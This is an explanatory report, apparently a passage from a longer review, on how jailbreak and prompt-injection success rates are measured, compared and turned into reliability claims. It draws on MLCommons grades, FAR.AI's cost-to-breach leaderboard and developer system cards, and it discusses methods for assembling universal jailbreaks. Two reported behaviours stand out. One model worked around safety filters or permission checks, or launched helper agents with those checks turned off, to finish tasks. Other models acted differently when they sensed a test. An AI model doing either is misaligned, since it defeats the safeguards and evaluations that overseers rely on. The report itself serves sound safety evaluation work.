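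A tester could separate some of these explanations by rewriting harmless requests in the same ways. If the model answers these requests with nonsense, it has failed to decode them, and if it refuses them, it is reacting to the form of the prompt. If it answers them correctly and refuses only the harmful ones, the low success rate is much better evidence of safety.

### When two success rates can be compared

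Chouldechova and colleagues say that careless comparisons of attack success rates are like a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Adding more patients wouldn't help, because the two figures measure different things. For a fair comparison, the success rates must estimate comparable quantities, and the tests must estimate those quantities accurately.

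In practice, several parts of the two tests have to match.

| What must match | What can happen if it does not |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests | One model looks less safe because its test included requests that it was allowed to answer. |
| Attempts per request | Chouldechova and colleagues broke Llama 2 7B on 83 percent of requests by sending each plain prompt 50 times, with no jailbreak. |
| Judge | Beyer and colleagues found gaps of up to 25 percent between two common judges on particular attacks. |
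| Attacker's budget and tools | Hong and colleagues raised one attack's success rate from 27 to 61 percent by changing only the helper model that wrote its prompts. |
| System settings | Beyer and colleagues got anything from 71 to 85 percent from one attack on one model. |

The 83 percent is close to the 88 percent Chu and colleagues reported for the best of 17 jailbreaks on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of a jailbreak's apparent success can come from repetition. Chouldechova and colleagues want anyone who presents a new jailbreak to show that it beats the same number of plain attempts.

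Attacks given the same number of attempts can still have different budgets. Beyer and colleagues calculate that one well-known optimization attack, at its usual settings, runs the model 256,000 times to optimize a prompt and then generates a single reply. Another attack generates up to 60 replies and uses a second model to improve the prompt after each one. Someone with their own computers may prefer the optimization attack, while someone who pays for each reply may prefer the other. Beyer and colleagues recommend fixing either the budget or the success rate and comparing attacks on the other.

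Testers who use the same judge for two systems also need to know that its error rates are similar for both, or correct for the difference, as the example of systems A and B showed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) criticises the account by Chouldechova and colleagues for not measuring how far the evidence falls short, or distinguishing the gaps that more data would close from those it would not. Their formula quantifies the effect of judge errors, but it does not give the number of replies that people need to label.

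To compare two models, testers should also use the same attacks on both. This is difficult across organisations, because two teams may use the same name for different collections of prompts. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard classification for MLCommons that sorts jailbreaks by how they manipulate the prompt, not by the harm they aim at. The four main families are changes of spelling or wording, encodings and unusual formats, open persuasion such as role-play, and the splitting or reordering of a request's parts. Each prompt belongs in exactly one of the lowest-level categories. With this scheme, a tester can check whether a model's score improved because the model changed or because the new test had more of the attacks the model already resisted.

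In its announcement that February, MLCommons (2026) stressed that the classification was not a benchmark release. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues withheld comparative results because they did not yet know how judge accuracy varied between types of attack, and feared that readers would draw the wrong conclusions. That was sensible, and the October benchmark shows that the problem remains. Its judges tended to label safe replies as unsafe, and the testers excluded a twelfth attack from the results because the judging system could not handle it properly.

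### Do the proposed remedies help?

Mu's results offer the best support for changing how judges work. JADES and StrongReject came first and second on both sets, and both judge in several steps instead of giving a single overall verdict. StrongReject checks whether the model refused, then scores how specific and convincing the answer is. Mu used the same language model for five of the six judges, so differences in procedure probably explain much of the gap between those five. However, the sets were small and entirely in English, and JADES's developers created one of them.

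Combining several judges is less promising. The Munich researchers found that judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously, which suggests that they share weaknesses. The researchers had more success with ReliableBench, a selection of the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate. Using only these requests raised average accuracy from below 60 percent to 70 percent, but almost a third of the verdicts were still wrong. Leaving out harms that are hard to judge also makes the test a less valid measure of overall safety.

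They also recommend collecting several flagged replies to each request, not just the first. If 22 percent of flagged replies are actually harmful and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten is harmful is 92 percent. The errors are probably not independent, though, since a judge may misread every reply to a particular request. Getting ten flagged replies also takes more attempts, so the tester is simulating a more persistent attacker.

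Human checks address the problem more directly. Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to report the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack, and Beyer and colleagues suggest that people check about 100 replies for every new attack or defence. That would be enough to reveal a judge that fails badly, but not to correct a low success rate precisely. If the judge wrongly flags 10 out of 100 harmless replies, the 95 percent confidence interval for its false positive rate runs from about 5 to 18 percent. In the invented example, the true success rate could then be anywhere between zero and 16 percent.

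Human checks also help when a defence is built like the judge. Rando and colleagues point out that a developer could put the judge inside a system and block every reply the judge flags. The system would then get a perfect score from that judge, even if it let through harmful replies that the judge missed.

Beyer and colleagues acknowledge a case for accepting imperfect tests. Small sets of requests let university researchers try ideas quickly, and 50 requests can be enough to show that an attack works if its effect is large. Image generation improved rapidly while researchers used measures that disagreed with human perception, so flawed tests don't always prevent progress. Automatic judges may also be the only practical way to assess millions of replies.

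This defence is convincing for research that looks for weaknesses, because one harmful reply that a person has verified proves that a model can fail. It is weaker when a company chooses between models based on a difference of a few percentage points, since any of the errors described here could produce a difference that large.

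## How low must the failure rate be for a model to count as reliable?

No single failure rate separates reliable models from unreliable ones. Engineers who build aircraft, reactors and chemical plants decide how often they can tolerate a failure, given the harm it would do, and then look for evidence that the system fails less often than that. Both steps are hard when the system is a language model, and an attacker makes the second much harder.

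### The graver the consequence, the rarer the failure

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment, such as a device that shuts down a boiler when the pressure gets too high. It sorts protective functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a function needed no more than once a year, the level limits the probability that it fails when needed. For a function needed more often or continuously, the level limits the number of dangerous failures per hour.

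| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A function qualifies for SIL 4 if it fails less than one time in 10,000. Secondary accounts sometimes misstate these bands. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, give the SIL 4 requirement as a failure probability below 1 in 100,000, which is the bottom of the band.

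Engineers choose a level by working backwards from the harm. Suppose the boiler's pressure becomes dangerous once every five years, an explosion would kill someone, and the owner will tolerate one explosion in 10,000 years. The device must then work all but once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which calls for SIL 3. If the same event would only wreck the boiler, and the owner will tolerate that once a century, the device is allowed to fail one time in 20, and SIL 1 is enough.

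Aviation also sets stricter limits for more severe failures. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but allows up to one "major" failure per 100,000 flight hours. Major failures add to the crew's workload or reduce safety margins without endangering the aircraft.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for AI agents because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent. Their separate safety score still counts a severe violation as only four times as bad as a minor one, with weights of 1 and 0.25. An agent scores 0.99 whether it commits a severe violation on 1 percent of its tasks or a minor one on 4 percent. In aviation, the limits for major and catastrophic failures differ by a factor of 10,000. A company that uses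 this score would do well to set a separate limit for severe violations.

The Princeton researchers who advised the US government in March 2026 proposed 99.9 to 99.999 percent reliability for autonomous operation in critical infrastructure, or wherever a failure could endanger the public. They did not consider attackers in setting this range, and wrote that no agent at the time came close to it. They also asked NIST to write guidance that links reliability requirements to particular uses, as the SILs link them to consequences.

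The range is a judgement, and the researchers give no calculation for it. Whether it is strict enough depends partly on how many tasks the agent performs. At a million tasks a day, an agent with 99.9 percent reliability fails 1,000 times, and one with 99.999 percent fails ten times. The acceptable rate also depends on how severe the failures are, since a power company could easily tolerate ten badly formatted replies a day but not ten wrongly opened circuit breakers. An operator that expects N tasks a year and can tolerate L failures of a given severity in that time needs a failure rate no higher than L/N for that severity.

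These targets are arguably stricter than any we set for people, since few clerks or nurses get 99.999 percent of their tasks right. For ordinary mistakes, an employer might reasonably accept a model that makes fewer than the staff it replaces. The comparison with staff is weaker for attacks, because copies of a model share the same weaknesses in a way that clerks don't, and a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the rest.

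### What a clean test can establish

Suppose a tester draws n requests at random from the traffic a model will receive, and the model handles every one correctly. If its true failure rate is f, the probability of that result is (1 − f)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of f at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5 percent:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is almost equal to −f, so

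f ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes n independent tests without failing, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it works because a model with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95 percent of such series of n tests. If the model fails exactly once in n tests, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

| Reliability to be shown | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
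|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 470 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | 470,000 |

A model that only just meets a target of 1 failure in 1,000 requests will nearly always fail a test that requires 3,000 requests without a mistake, because its chance of passing is 5 percent. To have a 90 percent chance, it needs a failure rate of about 1 in 28,500. The test can also mislead if a developer repeats it on successive versions of a model. If 20 versions all fail once in 1,000 requests, one will probably pass by luck, and it would be wrong to release that version as the only one that reached 99.9 percent.

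The n tests must also be independent. Suppose a tester sends each of 225 prompts 100 times, roughly the size of Broadwater's deeper test, and sees no failures. Treating the 22,500 replies as independent gives a limit of 0.013 percent on the failure rate. But if each prompt either always fails or never does, the repetitions add no information, so n is 225 and the limit is 1.3 percent, a hundred times higher.

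The judge's errors also affect the calculation. If a judge misses a share m of the failures, a test of n replies with none flagged shows only that the failure rate is at most 3/[(1 − m)n]. With FAR.AI's judge, which missed 23.6 percent of successful attacks, a claim of 99.9 percent reliability would require about 3,900 unflagged replies instead of 3,000. A judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of good replies will flag about 30 in 3,000, so people have to check those replies before the test can count as clean.

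### The limits of proof by testing

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini asked whether anyone could show that software meets a target like aviation's. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below one per billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce that to about 342 years.

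They also argue that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give it only about an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. A failure-free record therefore justifies confidence about a future period only about as long as the record itself. If engineers need confidence about a million hours and have 1,000 hours of evidence, nearly all of that confidence must come from what the engineers believed before the test.

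Littlewood and Strigini considered where such prior confidence might come from. Engineers can extrapolate from the falling rate of failures as they repair a program, but the remaining faults are rare, and each repair brings a smaller improvement. They can have several teams write the same program and compare the outputs, but separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so the chance that all the versions fail together is higher than the product of their failure rates. They can point to good working methods, but nobody has measured how much those methods reduce the failure rate at this level. Combining this evidence helps, but not enough. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that some of this software may be as reliable as its makers hope, but concluded that nobody can demonstrate that before it goes into use.

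Language models are easier to test than flight software in that a model can answer 300,000 requests in a short time, so developers have enough computing power to test for 99.999 percent reliability. Checking whether the answers are right is harder. Someone who checks one reply a minute would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. A large service could eventually collect billions of replies from ordinary use, but any failures among them would already have affected users.

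The test results also apply only to the version of the system that was tested. A developer who changes the model or a filter can't simply add the next 1,000 tests without a failure to the last 1,000, because the change may have introduced new failures.

Safeguards can share mistakes too. If a model complies with 10 percent of attacks and a filter misses 1 percent of harmful answers, only 0.1 percent of attacks get through both, as long as their failures are independent. But an attacker will look for a prompt that defeats both, perhaps by asking for the answer in a form the filter can't read. The filter may add almost no protection against such a prompt.

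A clarification added to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, warns that in the model's alignment tests "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings."

### Why an attacker is not a random sample

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the average failure rate for the kind of traffic the tester sampled. Attackers look for the rare prompts that such a sample is likely to miss. If one in every ten million ordinary requests contains a phrasing that always makes the model fail, a test of 300,000 random requests has a 97 percent chance of missing it. The tester would need about 30 million requests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

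Testers can get around part of this by sampling attackers instead of prompts. If 30 skilled people each spend a week trying to break a system and all of them fail, the rule of three puts the chance that another such person would succeed in a week at no more than about 10 percent. This is the effort-to-breach approach described earlier, with effort fixed at one week, and each person's retries are already part of the trial. Showing 99.9 percent reliability this way would take 3,000 people, all of whom fail. Even then, the result would hold only for attackers like those in the test, and testers can't recruit people who use methods that haven't been invented yet.

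Even without an attacker, a test may be unrepresentative if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a figure from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Claude Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. Anthropic looked inside the model during automated audits of its behaviour and found signs in 43 percent of the transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The share was 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

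cheema complains that the card gives little or no indication of how the choices changed, or in which direction. The audits were not jailbreak tests, so the 43 percent can't be used to correct an attack success rate. But if a model is more careful when it suspects a test, 3,000 clean results say less about its behaviour in use, and a larger n does nothing to fix that.

### Estimating a range instead of a single figure

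A statistician can still work out what a developer's tests support when there are too few to prove a very low failure rate. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this called HIP-LLM. It defines reliability as the probability that a model completes the next n tasks without a failure, when the tasks come at random from a stated operational profile. If each task succeeds with probability θ, the model's reliability is θⁿ.

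Since nobody knows θ, the method begins with a prior, a probability distribution describing what an assessor believes about θ before testing. The test results then update it. Two assessors can reasonably start from different priors, so HIP-LLM uses a set of them and reports the range of answers they lead to.

In a simplified version, a sceptic starts by treating every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. An optimist starts with a belief equivalent to having seen one failure in about 1,000 earlier tests. After N clean tests, the sceptic's probability that the next 1,000 tasks will all succeed is (N + 1)/(N + 1,001), and the optimist's is (N + 999)/(N + 1,999).

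| Clean tests so far | Sceptic | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 9.2% | 52.4% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| 10,000 | 90.9% | 91.7% |

After 100 tests, each assessor's answer depends mostly on what they believed at the start, but after 10,000 the assessors nearly agree. The sceptic's 50 percent after 1,000 tests is the even chance that Littlewood and Strigini describe. Reporting both ends of the range lets readers see how much of the claimed reliability comes from the tests.

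The full method also divides tasks into domains, such as coding and law, and each domain into subdomains, such as Python and C++. Subdomains within a domain share a prior, so many Python tests can improve an estimate for C++ that is based on only a few C++ tests. Separate domains do not affect one another's estimates. The method then combines the success probabilities using the share of each kind of task in the operational profile.

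The mix matters even more over a run of tasks. If a model succeeds on 99 percent of coding tasks and 90 percent of legal tasks, its chance of completing ten tasks in a row is about 75 percent for a user whose work is 80 percent coding and about 42 percent for a user whose work is 80 percent law. If the assessor isn't sure of the mix, HIP-LLM can treat it as uncertain too. According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, two earlier statistical methods estimated failure rates from benchmarks but left the operational profile implicit, so their results hold only if the benchmark resembles actual use.

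HIP-LLM assumes that tasks are independent, with each one starting in a new chat with no memory of the last. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say the method does not suit long conversations or agents whose later steps depend on earlier ones. They also take the definition of failure and the scoring as given, so a judge's mistakes directly affect the estimated range.

HIP-LLM treats security as a separate property that needs its own threat model. It would be hard to extend to attacks because attackers keep changing the operational profile. Its separation between domains would probably fail as well. An assessor may learn little about a model's coding from its poor results in law, but a universal jailbreak that works on legal requests may also work on requests for malicious code.

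### What developers report

Developers publish several kinds of failure rate, and the most detailed recent ones concern prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers an August 2026 update to the card for the GPT-5.6 models, the generation before GPT-6 Astra. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, and on 3.77 percent of indirect attacks, which are hidden in emails, web pages or other material. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, generated the direct attacks. The other two models, Terra and Luna, failed on 3.32 and 2.94 percent of indirect attacks.

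OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of the harmful requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but Astra still does not refuse 8.5 percent of them. Some of those replies may be harmless, and OpenAI also runs filters outside the model, so 8.5 percent is not the rate at which users obtain dangerous help.

The summary of Anthropic's September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 describes harmful compliance mainly by comparison with earlier models. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests "somewhat more often" than recent Claude models, and it "rarely" refused harmless ones. The summary for Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, also relies on comparisons. Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 on every reported prompt injection test, but in tests without the commercial product's safeguards,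 it refused malicious requests to agents less often than any other model compared. These comparisons show whether a model is better or worse than the last one, but a buyer who has set a maximum failure rate needs to know the actual rate.

The summary for Mythos 5.1 gives one rate, from Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of the model. In fewer than 0.01 percent of completions, Mythos 5.1 worked around a safety filter or a broken permission check, or started helper agents with those checks turned off. No attacker was involved, and the model was trying to finish the user's task.

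The closest figure for needless refusal is the one already given for Fable 5, whose safeguards trigger in under 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that some of the requests caught are harmless, so needless blocking occurs in under 5 percent of sessions.

These rates are easier to compare with a safety target as expected events per million.

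| What the rate counts | Published rate | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| Successful direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 500 per million attacks |
| Successful indirect injections, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 37,700 per million attacks |
| Cybersecurity jailbreaks not refused, GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | 85,000 per million attempts |
| Safeguards bypassed to finish a task, Mythos 5.1 | Under 0.01% | Under 100 per million completions |
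| Sessions that trigger safeguards, Fable 5 | Under 5% | Under 50,000 per million sessions |

The rows can't be added or ranked because they use different units (attacks, completions and sessions). To convert an attack success rate into failures per million requests, an operator also has to estimate what share of requests are attacks. If one request in 1,000 contains an indirect injection, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate implies about 38 successful attacks per million requests, or about 377 if one in 100 does. TechRepublic notes that the percentages come from OpenAI's test environments and do not give the probability of a breach in actual use.

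Developers set thresholds for some risks, but the best-known ones concern what a model can do. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model reaches the first chemical and biological threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, and the second if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the second. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agrees but wants Anthropic to say what higher test results would have changed its decision.

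Capability thresholds help determine how strong safeguards need to be, but not how often they may fail. Anthropic comes closer to a severity-based standard when it reports finding no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak in Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. By the rule of three, the reassurance this offers depends on how many people looked and how hard they tried.

An operator can calculate the highest failure rate it can accept for a particular product. Suppose an email assistant reads a million messages a day and one in 10,000 contains a hidden instruction. That is 100 attacks a day, or 36,500 a year. At GPT-5.6 Sol's average rate for indirect attacks, nearly four would succeed every day. If each success only put a meeting in the wrong calendar, the operator might accept one a day. The attack success rate would then have to be 1 percent or less, and showing this would take about 300 attacks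 without a success. If each success exposed a customer's private files and the operator could accept only one a year, the rate would have to be 1 in 36,500, nearly 1,400 times lower than Sol's. Showing this would take about 110,000 attacks without a success, and the result would hold only while attackers used the kinds of attack in the test.

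## How are single ratings of a model's resistance to attack calculated?

To give a model a single rating, an evaluator has to decide what to measure, how to put different measurements on a common scale, and how much weight to give each. These decisions can change which of two models rates higher, even when evaluators agree on the test results. Three groups of evaluators decided differently, and one produced a weighted average, another a grade relative to a reference system, and the third a price in dollars.

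### A weighted average of eight measurements

Chen and colleagues published an early reliability score in 2024, covering thirteen models that newer ones have since replaced. The score combines eight measurements of each model's replies to jailbreak prompts: the attack success rate, four scores for toxic language, the number of grammatical errors, the length of the reply and its perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, in this case the much older GPT-2, predicts a text. Chen and colleagues treat low perplexity as a sign of fluent writing.

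These measurements have different units, so Chen and colleagues rescale each one to run from 0 for the worst of the thirteen models to 1 for the best. For a measurement x where lower is better, the rescaled value is

f(x) = 1 − (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

For length, where they count longer replies as better, it is

f(x) = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

The reliability score is the weighted average of the eight rescaled values. Chen and colleagues let users choose the weights, but they weight all eight equally in their published ranking, so attack success makes up one eighth of the score and toxic language makes up half.

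The effect is clearest for two models in the middle of the ranking, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and GPT-3.5-turbo.

| Measurement | Range over 13 models | Mistral | GPT-3.5 | Mistral, rescaled | GPT-3.5, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (%) | 5.45–34.64 | 34.64 | 10.84 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| Toxicity | 2.43–12.41 | 6.28 | 9.52 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Obscenity | 1.23–8.37 | 4.41 | 7.66 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
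| Insults | 0.22–1.89 | 0.92 | 1.10 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Threats | 0.03–0.15 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Grammatical errors | 2.55–11.73 | 8.26 | 2.79 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Length (tokens) | 133–330 | 330 | 133 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Perplexity | 5.79–10.29 | 7.89 | 6.53 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.54** | **0.51** |

Attacks succeeded on Mistral more often than on any other model, and more than three times as often as on GPT-3.5, yet Mistral has a higher reliability score than GPT-3.5. Mistral's replies were the longest and GPT-3.5's were the shortest, which puts Mistral a full point ahead on length. Without the length column, GPT-3.5 would lead by 0.58 to 0.48. It is strange to count length in a model's favour here, because a detailed harmful answer is usually longer than a good refusal.

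A user who cares mostly about jailbreaks could give attack success half of the weight and divide the rest equally among the other seven measurements. Mistral's score then falls to 0.31 and GPT-3.5's rises to 0.64. GPT-3.5 moves ahead of Mistral once attack success gets more than about 16 percent of the weight, a small increase from the 12.5 percent used in the published ranking. Chen and colleagues expected each user to choose this weight.

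Rescaling also causes a problem, because it stretches every range to the same length, however small. The threat scores of the best and worst models differ by only 0.12 points, while their attack success rates differ by 29 points. Both differences become 1 after rescaling and count equally in the average.

Each model's score also depends on which other models are in the comparison. GPT-4 has the highest perplexity of the thirteen models, perhaps because GPT-2 assesses more sophisticated writing poorly. Leaving out GPT-4 and recalculating the scores makes Mistral the worst model on perplexity and lowers its overall score from 0.54 to 0.51. Gemma-7B, which had been just behind Mistral, rises slightly and overtakes it, even though neither model's replies have changed.

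The attack success rate is an average over attacks of very different strength. Two of the ten jailbreaks succeeded only about 1 percent of the time across all the models, which lowers every model's rate. Mistral's average was 34.6 percent, but the most successful attack on it worked 72.7 percent of the time. For GPT-3.5, the average was 10.8 percent and the highest rate was 29.3 percent. An attacker who knows which attack works best on a model would succeed at the higher rate.

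### A grade relative to a reference system

MLCommons measures only the share of replies that a judge finds unsafe and does not include grammar in its rating. It converts that share into one of five grades by comparing it with a reference system's share. For the text version of the jailbreak test, Goel and colleagues chose the reference from open models that performed well on ordinary tasks and were small enough for others to run easily.

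The cut-offs in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* imply that about 15.4 percent of the reference system's replies were unsafe.

| Grade | Unsafe replies compared with the reference system | Share of unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | (Fixed limit, not relative) | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | Up to half as many | 0.1–7.7% |
| Good | Half to 1.5 times as many | 7.7–23.1% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times as many | 23.1–46.3% |
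| Poor | More than 3 times as many | Over 46.3% |

The same cut-offs apply to plain requests and to attacks, so readers can directly compare each system's safety grade with its jailbreak grade. Because systems are graded against a reference system, adding another model to the test does not change the other models' grades, as it does with the Chen score.

Changing the reference model can change a system's grade. Suppose a system gives unsafe replies 20 percent of the time, which earns it a grade of Good. If MLCommons replaced the reference with a newer model that gave unsafe replies only 6 percent of the time, the limit for Fair would drop to 18 percent and the same system would be graded Poor. A buyer may want this, because the grade then indicates how a system compares with its current competitors. But grades from different years would not show whether the system had improved.

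Only the top grade, Excellent, is an absolute standard, and the test is too small to show that a system meets it. The safety run has 1,200 requests, so a system can give at most one unsafe reply and still be rated Excellent. Even if it gives none, the rule of three shows only that its true rate of unsafe replies is probably below 0.25 percent, which is two and a half times the 0.1 percent limit.

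Goel and colleagues tested 39 text systems for the October 2025 draft release. On average, 79.89 percent of replies to the plain requests were safe, compared with 60.07 percent under attack. The share of unsafe replies roughly doubled, which is the difference between a grade of Good and a grade of Fair. Three systems got a safety grade of Very Good, and none got Excellent. No system got a jailbreak grade above Good. Thirty-five systems got a lower grade under attack, 29 by one level and six by two.

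The Resilience Gap averaged 19.8 points. Two invented systems show how the gap and the grades can point in different directions:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to plain requests | 60% | 99% |
| Safe replies under attack | 55% | 90% |
| Resilience Gap | 5 points | 9 points |
| Safety grade | Fair | Very Good |
| Jailbreak grade | Fair | Good |

System A has the smaller gap and keeps its grade, while B loses a level. But under attack, A gives unsafe replies 45 percent of the time and B only 10 percent. Similarly, in the actual results for the 39 systems, requests for sexual content had by far the smallest gap of the twelve hazard categories, at 6.4 points, but also the lowest share of safe replies both before and during the attacks. The largest gap, 25.7 points, was for hateful content, where the systems were safest before the attacks.

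The jailbreak grade depends heavily on which attacks MLCommons includes, since each counts equally. Suppose a system is tested with ten attacks. Two produce unsafe replies 80 percent of the time and the other eight 10 percent of the time, so the average is 24 percent and the grade is Fair. If the testers add five attacks that never work, the average drops to 16 percent and the grade rises to Good. An attacker would still use one of the two attacks that work 80 percent of the time. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that weak attacks dampen the score, and they found that all but one of their attacks reduced the share of safe replies by more than 30 points on at least one system.

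Errors by the judge could also shift a grade. On a set of replies with known labels, the judge missed 17.1 percent of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 29.7 percent of the safe ones. At those error rates, a system that never gave an unsafe reply would be graded Fair. The judge must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe replies to plain requests, because it flagged only 20 percent of all replies to those requests. But if it wrongly flags more replies under attack than for plain requests, some of the 19.8-point gap comes from the judge's errors. MLCommons warns that these error rates make the draft unsuitable for high-stakes decisions.

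Goel and colleagues also write that the grades do not assess risk. They accept that any number of unsafe replies above zero could be seen as almost equally dangerous, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. They intended the grades to help developers find and close the gap between ordinary safety and resistance to known jailbreaks. The draft results are anonymous, so buyers could not have used them to choose a system.

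MLCommons planned in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, with a more accurate judge and public leaderboards. Version 1.0 came out in October 2026. It is the test of eight open models by Maple, Yucel and colleagues described earlier, and the average Resilience Gap was about 7.6 points. This does not show that models have become more resilient since the draft, because the two tests used different models, requests and attacks.

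### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, rates models by effort to breach, measured as what an attacker would have to pay to find a universal jailbreak. Its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, covers July 2026 tests of four leading models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5.

The testers collected 67 publicly known or home-made jailbreak components and combined them into 1,500 candidate attacks. A program put together 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500 by hand. The testers tried each candidate in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

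To save money, the testers dropped weak candidate jailbreaks early. A candidate first had to work on at least half of eight harmful requests in an area, then on at least half of another 24. Those that passed both rounds were tested on the area's full set of 72 requests. A candidate that worked on at least 75 percent of these counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
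|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $58 and $278 are averages that FAR.AI calculated by dividing what it spent on the random search for each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They cover only the fee for using the model, and leave out the cost of building FAR.AI's software, the attacker's time and any accounts the developer might close. The technical report presents them as a way to compare models, not as the price a real attacker would pay.

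An average cost per jailbreak is also the wrong quantity for an attacker who needs only one. The report therefore contains a second estimate, for someone who tests candidates in random order and stops at the first universal jailbreak. This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and discards it if it works on fewer than four. If it survives, the attacker tests it on more requests, up to 103 in total. In simplified notation, the estimated cost is

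cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V / W) × R.

In this formula, c is the price of one attempt and s is the average chance that a candidate passes the eight-request screen. The expression in square brackets is therefore the average number of attempts per candidate. V is the number of candidates, and W is the sum of each candidate's probability of passing both the screen and the longer test. V/W is therefore the number of candidates an attacker should expect to try. R corrects for successful candidates that resemble one another.

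The figure of 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. With 103 requests, an attacker has a 5 percent chance of accepting a candidate whose true success rate is 75 percent, and an 80 percent chance of accepting one whose true success rate is 85 percent.

Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents and one candidate in ten passes the screen. The attacker makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate on average, which costs 35 cents. If V is 1,000 and W is 10, the attacker should expect to spend $35 going through 100 candidates. If R is 2, the final estimate is $70.

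R is 1 when the successful candidates have nothing in common beyond what every candidate shares, and it approaches 10 when ten equally successful candidates are nearly identical. The formula includes R because ten versions of one trick are a smaller weakness than ten separate tricks. That makes sense for a developer, who might be able to stop all ten versions with one repair. It fits the formula's attacker less well, because someone who picks candidates at random from a list finds the first working one just as quickly whether or not the working ones are similar.

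The table below gives the estimates for a first universal jailbreak. The "no screen" columns are for an attacker who skips the eight-request screen and gives every candidate the full test.

| Area | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5, no screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
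| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosive | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

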